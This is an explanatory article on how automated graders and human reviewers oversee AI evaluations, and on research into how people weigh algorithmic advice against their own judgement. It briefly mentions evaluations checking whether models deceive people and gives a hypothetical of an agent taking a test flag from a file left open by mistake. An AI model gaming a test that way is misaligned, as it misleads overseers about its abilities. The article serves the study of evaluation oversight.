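# Human oversight of AI evaluations, and how people weigh algorithmic advice against their own expertise

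## Where human judgement enters an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an artificial intelligence model, usually a large language model. This is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write answers and, with the right tools, carry out tasks on a computer. Developers, government institutes and outside firms run evaluations before a model's release, and the developer uses the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as find software flaws or carry out research tasks. A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves or how well its safeguards hold, for example, whether it deceives people or refuses harmful requests.

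The people who make release decisions rarely read a model's answers one by one. In an automated evaluation, a program, often another language model, grades the answers. Such tests are increasingly central to how organisations measure AI capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. They cover large numbers of answers and treat different models alike, but they leave reviewers judging one machine's output largely through another's. Whether human oversight works then depends on how an organisation arranges its checks, how far people move towards advice, and whether they should. Psychologists were studying the last two questions long before language models existed.

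### From test item to sign-off

A hypothetical capability evaluation has 200 open-ended questions about finding flaws in software. The developer decided in advance that a score of 50% would indicate a level of skill that calls for extra safeguards. The procedure roughly follows *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes how it tests models.

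Domain experts write the questions and, for each one, the grading guidance, which describes what makes an answer correct, partly correct or wrong. People make almost all the decisions at this stage, but the plan to grade by machine can influence them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that it can favour skills that are easy to score over the skills evaluators care about. Small faults of wording can also affect grades. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a question that asks only for the name of the British prime minister. If the guidance also mentions when the prime minister took office, an automated grader may mark down an answer that gives just the name. Their team at AISI puts questions through two or three rounds of trial answers and revision, and takes difficulty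 in grading as a sign that the guidance needs work. Evaluators who borrow an existing set of questions approve items instead of writing them, and the Network advises them to inspect the items by hand where they can. Later reviewers will struggle to notice mistakes made at this stage, because a score on a badly chosen question looks like any other score.

Next the model attempts the questions. Staff choose its prompts, tools and settings, and the model answers each question several times because its output varies between attempts. With five attempts, which is typical at AISI, the example produces 1,000 answers of perhaps 100 to 400 words each. In tests where the model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, reviewers read the transcript. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes this as a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and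 reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools return. Nobody needs to watch the attempts as they happen, and by the time a person looks, the model has already answered some questions and refused others. Prompts that suit the model badly will make it look less capable than it is, and a developer could release it without knowing what it can do. If staff tune the prompts on the same questions they later use for the test, the score will be too high.

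An automated grader then compares each answer with the guidance. In Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's published example prompt, the grader reasons step by step and then gives one of four letters: C for correct, P for partially correct, I for incorrect or critically misleading, or N for no answer. It must treat the guidance as exhaustive and choose N if it is unsure whether an answer is a refusal. For a new AI system, human experts typically grade 50 answers from each question set so that staff can compare their grades with the automated ones. In the example, the other 950 answers are graded only by the machine.

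Suppose that unclear guidance on 20 questions leads the grader to mark 100 correct answers as incorrect. The model got 520 of its 1,000 answers right, which is above the line, but it is recorded as getting only 420 right. A random sample of 50 answers would contain about five of the misgraded ones, probably enough for an attentive expert to see a pattern. If the fault affected only 10 answers, the sample would include none of them about 60% of the time, though a fault that small would rarely change the verdict.

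Staff now condense 1,000 letter grades into a few figures and paragraphs. Suppose the grader gave 300 answers an N, for not attempted, and the model scored 42% on all answers and 60% on those it attempted. Both figures are accurate, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen find it informative to distinguish them, since a model may decline a question for reasons unrelated to skill. With the threshold at 50%, the choice of headline figure determines whether the model reaches it. Before it starts working with the model, the AI Security Institute reduces this discretion by approving the experiments and a draft report, including the form of its headline statements. Readers of the summary normally don't see the answers or the grades. If a language model wrote the first draft, the selection of which failures to mention was also automated.

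The summary can determine how much more human attention the model gets. The AI Security Institute describes a pilot scheme in which quick automated tests come first and concerning or surprising results trigger slower work, including probing by domain experts. If the automated tests score a model too low, those experts may never examine it.

Someone then makes the threshold finding, which is a decision about whether the model has reached a capability level that the developer's safety policy names in advance. This person has the summary and perhaps results from expert probing or comparisons with human performance, but the discussion starts from the automated score. The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to define in advance which results count as above a threshold, but cautions against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, so someone still has to weigh the evidence. If the finding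 is wrongly negative, the model is released with safeguards that are too weak, and if it is wrongly positive, the developer delays or restricts the model without good reason.

The last step is sign-off, in which a named person or body records the decision that the evidence is good enough to proceed. Organisations differ in who has this power. In its system card (the public report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic states that it deployed the model under a named safety standard, "informed by the testing described here". A signatory who works from a report of this kind is the person furthest from the raw material. They see a figure of 42%, which doesn't show that the guidance on those 20 questions was ambiguous.

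### The judge-advisor experiment

At several of these steps, a reviewer forms a view and then sees a machine's. Psychologists reproduce this situation in the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one.

In Schultze and Chen's *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), participants play a meteorologist. They estimate a city's yearly rainfall using zero to five imperfect measurements and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see a simulated colleague's estimate, along with the number of measurements behind it, and estimate again. The advisor can also be an algorithm. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had participants forecast river levels for a flood-protection agency over ten rounds. Everyone saw the same numerical advice,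 but one group believed it came from an algorithm and the other believed it came from a human expert. This design isolates the effect of the label. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight for the same reason.

The usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

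Suppose a reviewer reads some transcripts and estimates a 10% chance that a model has passed a threshold. The automated analysis gives 50%, and the reviewer then revises the estimate to 20%. The reviewer has moved 10 of a possible 40 points toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean adopting it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, write the same relation as a weighted average, which here is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

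Whether 0.25 was a sensible weight depends on how much the judge and the advisor each know. Schultze and Chen can work out the best weight for rainfall because they control this. It is 0.5 if both have equally many measurements, 1 if only the advisor has any, and 0 if only the judge has any. A threshold finding has no comparable count of measurements. The reviewer may have read 30 transcripts closely while the analysis covers all of them superficially, and both may rest on the same faulty questions.

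### Where the formula breaks down

The measure needs a first estimate, so it cannot describe a reviewer who saw the machine's answer before forming a view. It is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. A reviewer who starts at 10% and receives advice of 10% may still become far more confident. Schultze and Chen had to drop four such trials in one experiment. They asked about confidence separately, which is a reasonable precaution for a review as well. Advice close to the first estimate can inflate the weight. If a reviewer starts at 10%, receives advice of 12% and ends at 14%, the weight is 2.

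Reviewers sometimes overshoot the advice or move away from it. If a reviewer's first estimate is 10% and the advice is 50%, a final estimate of 60% gives a weight of 1.25 and a final estimate of 5% gives −0.125. Researchers commonly raise negative weights to 0 and lower weights above 1 to 1. Schultze and Chen set their lower limit at −1 instead, because some of their advice was worthless by design and raising every negative weight to 0 would have exaggerated how much people used it. Leffrang and colleagues use the absolute values of the numerator and denominator, so a reviewer who moves from 10% to 5% gets the same weight, 0.125, as one who moves to 15%. Comparing weights between studies therefore requires checking which convention each one used.

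An average can also hide differences between reviewers. The mean weight is 0.25 whether four reviewers each move a quarter of the way towards the advice or one adopts it completely and three ignore it, but an organisation would want to respond to those groups quite differently. Himmelstein and Budescu's model therefore assigns separate probabilities to declining, adopting and compromising. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose replacing the ratio with weights from a statistical regression, partly because of the ratio's measurement problems.

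### Yes-or-no verdicts and the basic terms

Many review decisions are about whether a transcript passes or fails, so there is no distance between answers to measure. For example, a test may require an agent to retrieve a string of text, the "flag", from a practice computer. A program records a pass if the agent submits the right string.

Over-reliance means accepting machine advice that was wrong. For example, the grading program records a pass, and the reviewer confirms it even though the transcript shows that the agent found the flag in a file that staff had left open by mistake. The result overstates the model's ability to break into computers. Under-reliance means rejecting machine advice that was right, as when the agent gets in by a legitimate but unfamiliar route and the reviewer, not recognising the method, changes a correct pass to a fail. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025),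 in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. A reviewer can distrust the grading program and still confirm its grades without checking them because the deadline is close.

For verdicts like these, researchers count how often people switch to the advised answer. For example, a reviewer might grade 100 transcripts alone, then see the automated grader's verdicts and have a chance to revise. The two initially agree on 80 transcripts. On the other 20, the grader is right 12 times and the reviewer 8 times. The reviewer switches to the grader's verdict in 6 of the 12 cases where the grader is right and 2 of the 8 where it is wrong.

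| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction: final verdicts that match the grader | (80 + 8) / 100 | 0.88 |
| Switch fraction: disagreements in which the reviewer switched | 8 / 20 | 0.40 |
| Under-reliance: grader right, reviewer did not switch | 6 / 12 | 0.50 |
| Over-reliance: grader wrong, reviewer switched | 2 / 8 | 0.25 |

The agreement and switch fractions follow the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), and the two reliance rates follow *Adjust for Trust* (2025). The 88% agreement overstates reliance, because 80 of the 88 matches existed before the reviewer saw any advice. For this reason, the definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) covers only cases in which human and machine differ. Raees and Papangelis discuss a weakness of the switch fraction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Someone can follow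 an accurate system in every case and do well without ever telling good advice from bad. The two reliance rates address this by separating the switches according to who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the complements of these rates, which are the share of correct advice that a person accepts (here 0.50) and the share of wrong advice that a person resists (0.75).

None of these counts identify the transcripts among the 80 that the reviewer and grader misjudge in the same way. The split by who was right also requires knowing the right answer. A panel can usually establish that for a single transcript, but for a threshold finding it may not be known until long after release, if ever.

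Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. For example, a reviewer might see "pass" at the top of a long transcript and scroll to the end without following the tool calls. If the grade is right, the record looks the same as that of a careful review, but the habit leads to over-reliance as soon as a grade is wrong.

Perceived expertise is how skilled a person believes they are, which can differ from how well they perform when tested. A specialist in website security might feel fully qualified to grade transcripts about operating system flaws but give the right verdict on only 12 of 20 transcripts with known answers. Ibrahim and colleagues list overestimating one's own ability as one cause of under-reliance, and people with real expertise often discount algorithmic advice too. A reviewer who confidently overrules an automated grader may therefore be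 right or wrong, and only a test against known answers can show which.

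## How experts and non-experts weigh algorithmic advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm perform. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people give the same advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm. The studies differ in what participants knew about the algorithm's performance when they decided, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Reviewers in an AI evaluation differ in the same way, since some have never checked an automated grader's work and others remember its last mistake.

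### Before and after an algorithm errs

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and human ones, either their own or another participant's. Some first saw how the algorithm, the human or both had performed, and others chose without that information. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The algorithm was more accurate on average, so avoiding it tended to leave participants with worse estimates.

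Participants who had seen no results, by contrast, either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent, as Logg and colleagues point out. The 2015 experiments are therefore evidence about how people react to errors, although later authors have cited them as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

Logg and colleagues studied people who had no track record by which to judge the advice. In their first experiments the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so they could truthfully describe it as coming either from people or from an algorithm. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true figure was 164) and guessed again. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions,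 and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction (how much one stranger would like another). In the photograph experiment, confidence rose by 8.6 points out of 100 after advice labelled as algorithmic and by 4.5 after advice labelled as human. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the romantic attraction experiment, they predicted on average that human advice would get more weight.

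The human advisors in these experiments were ordinary participants, which limits how far the result generalizes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cites earlier studies in which people gave more weight to forecasts from human experts than to forecasts from algorithms. These findings are compatible, since a person can rank an expert above an algorithm and an algorithm above a stranger. Logg and colleagues note that it is unclear how much weight a single expert deserves, so preferring the expert isn't clearly a mistake. The alternative to an automated grader is usually a skilled colleague, so people's preference for algorithms over strangers may not add much to the weight they give the grader.

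In their third experiment, Logg and colleagues told 403 people that they would estimate where a US state ranked by its number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any data about the state, participants chose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. When the person was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in the two groups, with mean ratings of 3.80 and 3.72, but people rated their own future estimate at 2.86 and another participant's at 2.53. The drop from 88% to 66% therefore seems to reflect people's higher opinion of themselves rather than a lower opinion of the algorithm. These participants had not yet made an estimate, whereas a reviewer who has already graded a transcript has a verdict to defend and may be harder to persuade.

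Visible errors may not always turn people against an algorithm. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tested whether mixing human and algorithmic advice would reduce this aversion. They ran two preregistered studies and gave participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect. They found no aversion to reduce, and participants gave identical advice more weight when they believed that an algorithm had produced at least part of it.

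The method may explain the difference. Participants in the 2015 experiments had to choose one source and rely on it entirely, whereas participants in a judge-advisor experiment see the advice and can move their own estimate part of the way towards it. An organisation deciding whether to keep an automated grader after an embarrassing mistake faces the all-or-nothing choice. A reviewer who reads a score and adjusts an estimate is closer to Darrah and colleagues' participants, and one known mistake may affect that reviewer less.

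### Professionals who discounted all advice

The participants so far had no special knowledge of the task. For their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, and compared them with 301 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and made three forecasts, one about business and two about geopolitics. They then received identical advice and answered again. Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from humans. The advice on the forecasts came from participants in a forecasting tournament.

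The online participants gave more weight to the advice when they believed that it came from an algorithm. The professionals discounted it heavily whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person, so this isn't algorithm aversion. Across both labels, they gave the advice about 0.6 standard deviations less weight than the online participants did, and less than the weight of 0.30 that is typical of such experiments. An organisation whose specialists ignore an automated grader might therefore gain little by replacing it with a human second reader, since the specialists may ignore that person too.

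Logg and colleagues also report that the professionals' reluctance hurt their accuracy. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but the online participants did better when it was labelled as algorithmic. This finding is weaker than the one about discounting because it rests on three forecasts. The researchers scored these with the Brier score, which measures error from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong).

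| Forecast question | Outcome | Advice | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | No | 20% | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | Yes, on 29 December | 12% | 1.55 |
| Will the United Kingdom formally start leaving the EU before July 2017? | Yes, in March | 54% | 0.42 |

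Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.50 on each. Someone who adopted the advice completely would have done worse, averaging 0.68, because of the sanctions question. On that question, a forecaster who began at 30% and ignored the advice would have scored 0.98, while one who moved halfway towards the advice, to 21%, would have scored 1.25. The online participants' advantage probably came from the other two questions, where moving towards the advice usually helped. With three different events, the professionals' resistance to the advice might have looked like good judgement.

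Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differed in more than expertise. Only 3 of the 70 professionals were women, compared with 154 of the 301 online participants, and the professionals were on average seven years older. The professionals also heard about the survey through professional email lists and competed for an iPad instead of $10. Any of these differences could affect comparisons between the groups, but comparisons between labels within a group are sound because Logg and colleagues assigned the labels at random.

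The experiment did not establish that the professionals were better forecasters. They reported making forecasts at work more often than the non-experts did (3.73 against 2.29 on a seven-point scale), but that doesn't show they were more accurate. The main analysis also pools all four tasks, including the photograph and the car deliveries, where Logg and colleagues expected the professionals to feel no more expert than anyone else. A general habit of relying on their own judgement could therefore explain the result as well as their knowledge of geopolitics could. Logg and colleagues cite some support for the broader pattern from another profession. In earlier work, attorneys estimating verdicts gave advice less weight than law students did.

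### Self-rated experts and advice written by a language model

If occupation is a poor guide to skill, some of the effect may come from people believing they are experts. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured that belief directly and used advice written by a language model. They recruited 600 people online and analysed 455, after excluding those who failed checks that they were paying attention, understood the instructions and were human. Participants rated three statements about themselves, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment", from 1 to 5. The 115 who averaged about 3.67 or more counted as experts, regardless of their qualifications.

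Each participant made eight decisions about topics such as retirement savings, credit cards and share prices. Every question had four or five options, two of them sound and the rest clearly inferior. Participants chose an option, rated their confidence, read the AI's response and could then change their answer. Wolczynski and colleagues had prepared the responses beforehand with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked them by hand. Each was usually 150 to 250 words long and explained the reasoning before recommending an option. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

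One group received advice on every decision. The other group received none on two of the middle four decisions, when the AI displayed only "No advice available." Wolczynski and colleagues had told this group that the AI gave advice only when it would be highly valuable, but they chose the decisions without advice at random so that the advice would be equally good in both groups. They measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice. On these decisions, the AI always recommended a sound option that the participant had not chosen, so accepting the advice meant switching to that option.

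| Group | First answer sound | Accepted the advice | Final answer sound | Confidence in own first answer (0–100) | Confidence in the AI's advice (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, always advised | 65% | 38.2% | 78% | 70 | 78 |
| Self-rated experts, AI sometimes silent | 71% | 53.3% | 87% | 69 | 76 |
| Others, always advised | 61% | 73.4% | 90% | 47 | 69 |
| Others, AI sometimes silent | 60% | 68.1% | 85% | 47 | 65 |

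When every decision came with advice, self-rated experts accepted it about half as often as the others did. Their first answers were barely more accurate (65% against 61%), though they were far more confident in them. After the advice, the people who didn't consider themselves experts were more accurate by 12 percentage points.

However, refusing to switch was often not a mistake, because in 65% of cases the always-advised experts had already picked a sound option and the AI was recommending an equally good one. The 38.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often good advice was wasted. The change in wrong answers is better evidence of under-reliance. Among self-rated experts, the share of wrong answers fell from 35% to 22%, so they corrected a little over a third of their errors. Among the others, it fell from 39% to 10%, so they corrected about three-quarters.

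The same figures show a weakness in the group that did better. Its members accepted the advice 73.4% of the time, although only 39% of their first answers were wrong. Even if they accepted it every time their first answer was wrong, they must also have abandoned a sound answer in more than half of the cases where they had one. This did no harm here because the AI always recommended something equally good. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, the same readiness to switch would have led to over-reliance, and the experiment can't show which group would then have done better.

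Sometimes withholding advice raised acceptance among self-rated experts by 15 points and lowered it among the others by 5. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant, but the drop among the others could be chance. Among the experts, withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than made them more enthusiastic about the advice. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early in the session and 41.4% later on. Among experts who sometimes received none, acceptance went from 60.6% to 67.2%. These percentages come from only 182 answers, and the decline in the first group falls just short of conventional significance.

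Wolczynski and colleagues also tried to separate believed from actual skill. They replaced the self-ratings with participants' accuracy on the first two decisions, and then on the first six, and found that neither predicted how people responded to the silences. They conclude that belief in one's competence, rather than competence itself, drives the effect. The test only partly supports this conclusion, because a handful of multiple-choice questions measures skill crudely and the analysis concerns the reaction to silence rather than willingness to take advice in general. The participants were also members of the public in a session of about 15 minutes. The researchers deliberately oversampled people at both ends of the scale, including 100 with active trading accounts, so the sample does not represent any profession.

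The four-point gap in initial accuracy may be the most useful number for someone choosing reviewers, because a confident reviewer and a hesitant one can be about equally good at the task and still treat an automated grade in opposite ways.

### What the pooled results add

How much weight people give advice in a single experiment depends on the task. Across 129 independent samples from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants in total, the mean weight of advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true mean may be somewhat lower, because there are signs that studies with low weights went unpublished.

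The advisor's reputation mattered most. People gave a mean weight of 0.48 to advisors who seemed likely to give good advice, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those who seemed likely to give poor advice. The difference between the last two isn't statistically significant, so people appear to treat an unknown advisor much like a bad one. When they knew nothing special about the advisor, they also gave advice more weight on subjective or uncertain questions (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). Age, gender and living in a more individualist country made no detectable difference. The pooled analysis did not cover the expertise of the person receiving the advice, and researchers could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results, so the analysis is better evidence of how reputation affects people than of whether they can tell good advice from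 bad.

These experiments mostly concern how much advice people take, whatever its source. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, concerns the choice between human and machine. It combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants and expresses each as Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. A positive value means that people favoured the AI. The review predicted that people would do so only when the AI seems more capable than a human at the task and the task doesn't call for treatment tailored to an individual. The average was 0.27 when both were true and −0.50 otherwise, which means that people favoured humans in the remaining cases.

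Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, and when researchers measured attitudes instead of behaviour. It was stronger in studies where each participant met only one condition, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The finding about attitudes matters for surveys of reviewers, because people who say they value an automated grader may not act on its grades.

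A supplementary analysis for *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the results into four groups, splitting both conditions at the median.

| Perceived capability of the AI | Need for personal treatment | Mean d |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 |
| High | High | −0.36 |
| Low | High | −0.40 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 |

People are most averse to AI when a task doesn't call for personal treatment and the AI seems bad at it. Evaluation work rarely calls for personal treatment, so if this pattern carries over, reviewers' acceptance of an automated grader should depend on how capable they think it is. They might welcome automated grading of short factual answers but resist it for judging whether a model deceived a user. An analytical task isn't enough to make people favour AI. In the review, ratings of how much logical reasoning a task involved did not predict where people would favour AI when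 used in place of the capability ratings.

These averages may not hold for a particular team. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated the AI's capability and the need for personalisation in each study, so the framework links the results to the coders' impressions, not the participants'. Results also vary a great deal within each group. Even in the most favourable group, the range expected to contain 80% of new studies runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study could easily find aversion. The included articles also date from 2022 or earlier, and most people's experience of AI advice has changed since then.

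### Competing explanations

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people discount advice, and the experiments above help distinguish between them. One is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the advisor's conclusion. This would apply to both human and machine advisors, which is consistent with how the professionals behaved in the experiment by Logg and colleagues. It also fits the finding that people take more advice when a question is difficult or they report knowing little about it, since they then have fewer reasons of their own. If this explanation is right, an automated grader that returns only a letter would be especially easy to discount. But giving people the advisor's reasons doesn't seem to be enough. The self-rated experts in the financial experiment read a detailed argument each time and still rejected the advice more often than not. No comparison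 group received a recommendation without an argument, so the explanations may still have helped somewhat.

Overconfidence explains more of that result. Self-rated experts used the AI's advice less than the others did, even though they had more confidence in it, rating it 78 out of 100 compared with 69. They also had much more confidence in themselves. They rated the advice only 8 points above their own first answers, while the others rated it 22 points above theirs. People's use of advice seems to depend on how they compare the advisor with themselves, as it did when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own in the airline experiment. If so, assuring specialists that a grader is accurate may change little, because they may already believe it. Overconfidence may not be the reason, though. The financial experiment offered two sound options, so a participant could find the AI's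 argument convincing and still see no reason to switch.

Neither the national security professionals nor the self-rated financial experts learned whether the advice was right before they responded to it. Dietvorst and colleagues' account, in which people rely less on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, therefore can't explain how either group behaved. Visible mistakes may still add to discounting where feedback exists, as it often does for individual grades.

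Wolczynski and colleagues favour a different explanation, that reconciling advice with one's own view takes effort. Each recommendation makes a confident person reconsider a question that felt settled. After the last decision, they asked participants how mentally demanding it had been to understand the AI and judge when to rely on it. Self-rated experts who had received advice every time averaged 2.64 on a five-point scale, against 2.14 for those who had sometimes received none. Participants who did not rate themselves as experts averaged 2.81 in both conditions. In support, Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped engaging with AI input because of the work it created.

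The pattern fits, but effort explains only a small part of the effect, and much of the rise remains unexplained. In Wolczynski and colleagues' statistical model, reduced effort raised the experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, out of a total rise of about 15. Participants also reported effort only once, at the end, so those who had decided to ignore the AI might have described it as tiresome. The researchers did rule out some alternatives. Experts who had met more disagreement from the AI were no less likely to accept its advice later, which counts against simple irritation, and the silences did not make them more confident in the AI's advice.

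*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that experts discounted AI advice differently depending on what it recommended, whereas the explanations above all treat discounting as uniform. In two randomised experiments, a field study and an interview study, experts assessed possible investments using explicit knowledge, which can be written down as criteria, and tacit knowledge, which is judgement that people find hard to put into words. They thought that AI handled the explicit criteria well but doubted its grasp of tacit knowledge. AI advice against an investment significantly influenced their evaluations, because failing the explicit criteria was reason enough to say no. Advice in favour had no significant effect, because the experts believed that a sound recommendation to invest needed both kinds of knowledge. It prompted them to examine the tacit side themselves, and they often ended up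 disagreeing with the AI. Advice from humans did not produce the same asymmetry, so a general fear of losses is an unlikely cause.

Reviewers of AI evaluations could plausibly behave the same way. A specialist might accept an automated grader's finding that an agent broke a written rule, but recheck any transcript in which the grader found nothing worrying. That would be a sensible division of labour if the specialist's tacit judgement is good, but a source of bias if it isn't. A single acceptance rate for all the grader's verdicts would hide this pattern, so anyone measuring reliance should calculate separate rates for passes and fails.

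## When human review makes the verdict better or worse

A reviewer can be right to follow an automated grader or to discount it, depending on how accurate each is and whether they make the same mistakes. Under some simplifying assumptions, one can calculate how much weight advice deserves and how many of a machine's errors a reviewer must catch to improve on it. In experiments, doctors and other decision-makers often fell short of these benchmarks.

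### How much weight an estimate deserves

Suppose that a reviewer and an automated analysis each estimate the percentage of tasks a model can complete. Assume that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If the reviewer gives the advice a weight of $k$, the final estimate has an average squared error, or variance, of

$$k^2\sigma_{\text{advice}}^2 + (1-k)^2\sigma_{\text{own}}^2$$

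where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each estimate's errors. The variance is smallest where its derivative, $2k\sigma_{\text{advice}}^2 - 2(1-k)\sigma_{\text{own}}^2$, equals zero, which gives the best weight:

$$k = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{advice}}^2}$$

If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the analysis's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the best weight to give the analysis is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. The final estimate's errors then have a standard deviation of about 4.5, which is lower than for either estimate alone. A reviewer who used 0.39, the mean weight in judge-advisor experiments, would end up with 6.4, which is better than their own 10 but worse than the 5 they would get by copying the analysis. In this example, any weight below 0.6 makes the final estimate worse than the analysis alone.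 The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave advice even less weight than 0.39.

The assumption that errors are unrelated often fails. A reviewer and a grader who both rely on the same ambiguous guidance will tend to be wrong together. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the best weight becomes

$$k = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 - \rho\,\sigma_{\text{own}}\sigma_{\text{advice}}}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{advice}}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{own}}\sigma_{\text{advice}}}$$

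With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice in the example rises from 0.8 to 1, so adding the reviewer's estimate no longer improves on the advice. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 10, their average has a standard deviation of 7.1 when the errors are unrelated, but 8.7 when the correlation is 0.5. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who may combine the two sources imperfectly. In their model, whether AI helps depends on two main factors, one of which is how much its recommendation adds to what the person already knows.

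### How many errors a reviewer must catch

For yes-or-no verdicts, let $a$ be the share of verdicts that the machine gets right. The reviewer wrongly overturns a share $w$ of those and catches a share $c$ of the machine's wrong verdicts. The accuracy of machine and reviewer together is

$$a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

Suppose an automated grader is right on 95% of 2,000 transcripts. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 3% of its correct verdicts and catches half of its errors introduces 57 mistakes and removes 50, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.65%.

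Review improves accuracy only if $c$ is greater than $aw/(1-a)$, which is 57% in this example. This threshold rises as the machine becomes more accurate, because there are more correct verdicts to overturn and fewer errors to catch.

| Grader's accuracy | Share of errors the reviewer must catch if $w$ is 1% | If $w$ is 3% | If $w$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 12% | 40% |
| 90% | 9% | 27% | 90% |
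| 95% | 19% | 57% | Impossible |
| 99% | 99% | Impossible | Impossible |

If a reviewer wrongly overturns 3% of the grader's correct verdicts ($w$ = 3%), review makes the verdicts less accurate overall once the grader is right more than about 97.1% of the time, even if the reviewer catches every error. So if an organisation upgrades its grader but leaves its review process unchanged, review that used to improve the verdicts could start making them worse.

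This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in an AI evaluation. Suppose the 50 errors the reviewer caught were all dangerous actions that the grader had missed, and the 57 errors the reviewer introduced were all false alarms. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the review was worth having despite the lower accuracy. Whoever designs a review should therefore decide which errors it is meant to catch before judging it by its accuracy.

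A high $w$ indicates under-reliance on the grader, and a low $c$ indicates over-reliance. The two rates concern different transcripts, so improving one need not improve the other, and a reviewer can do badly on both. A general instruction to trust the grader more, or less, will usually reduce one problem and worsen the other.

### Combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The differences below are in Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. Positive values mean that the combination did better.

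| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
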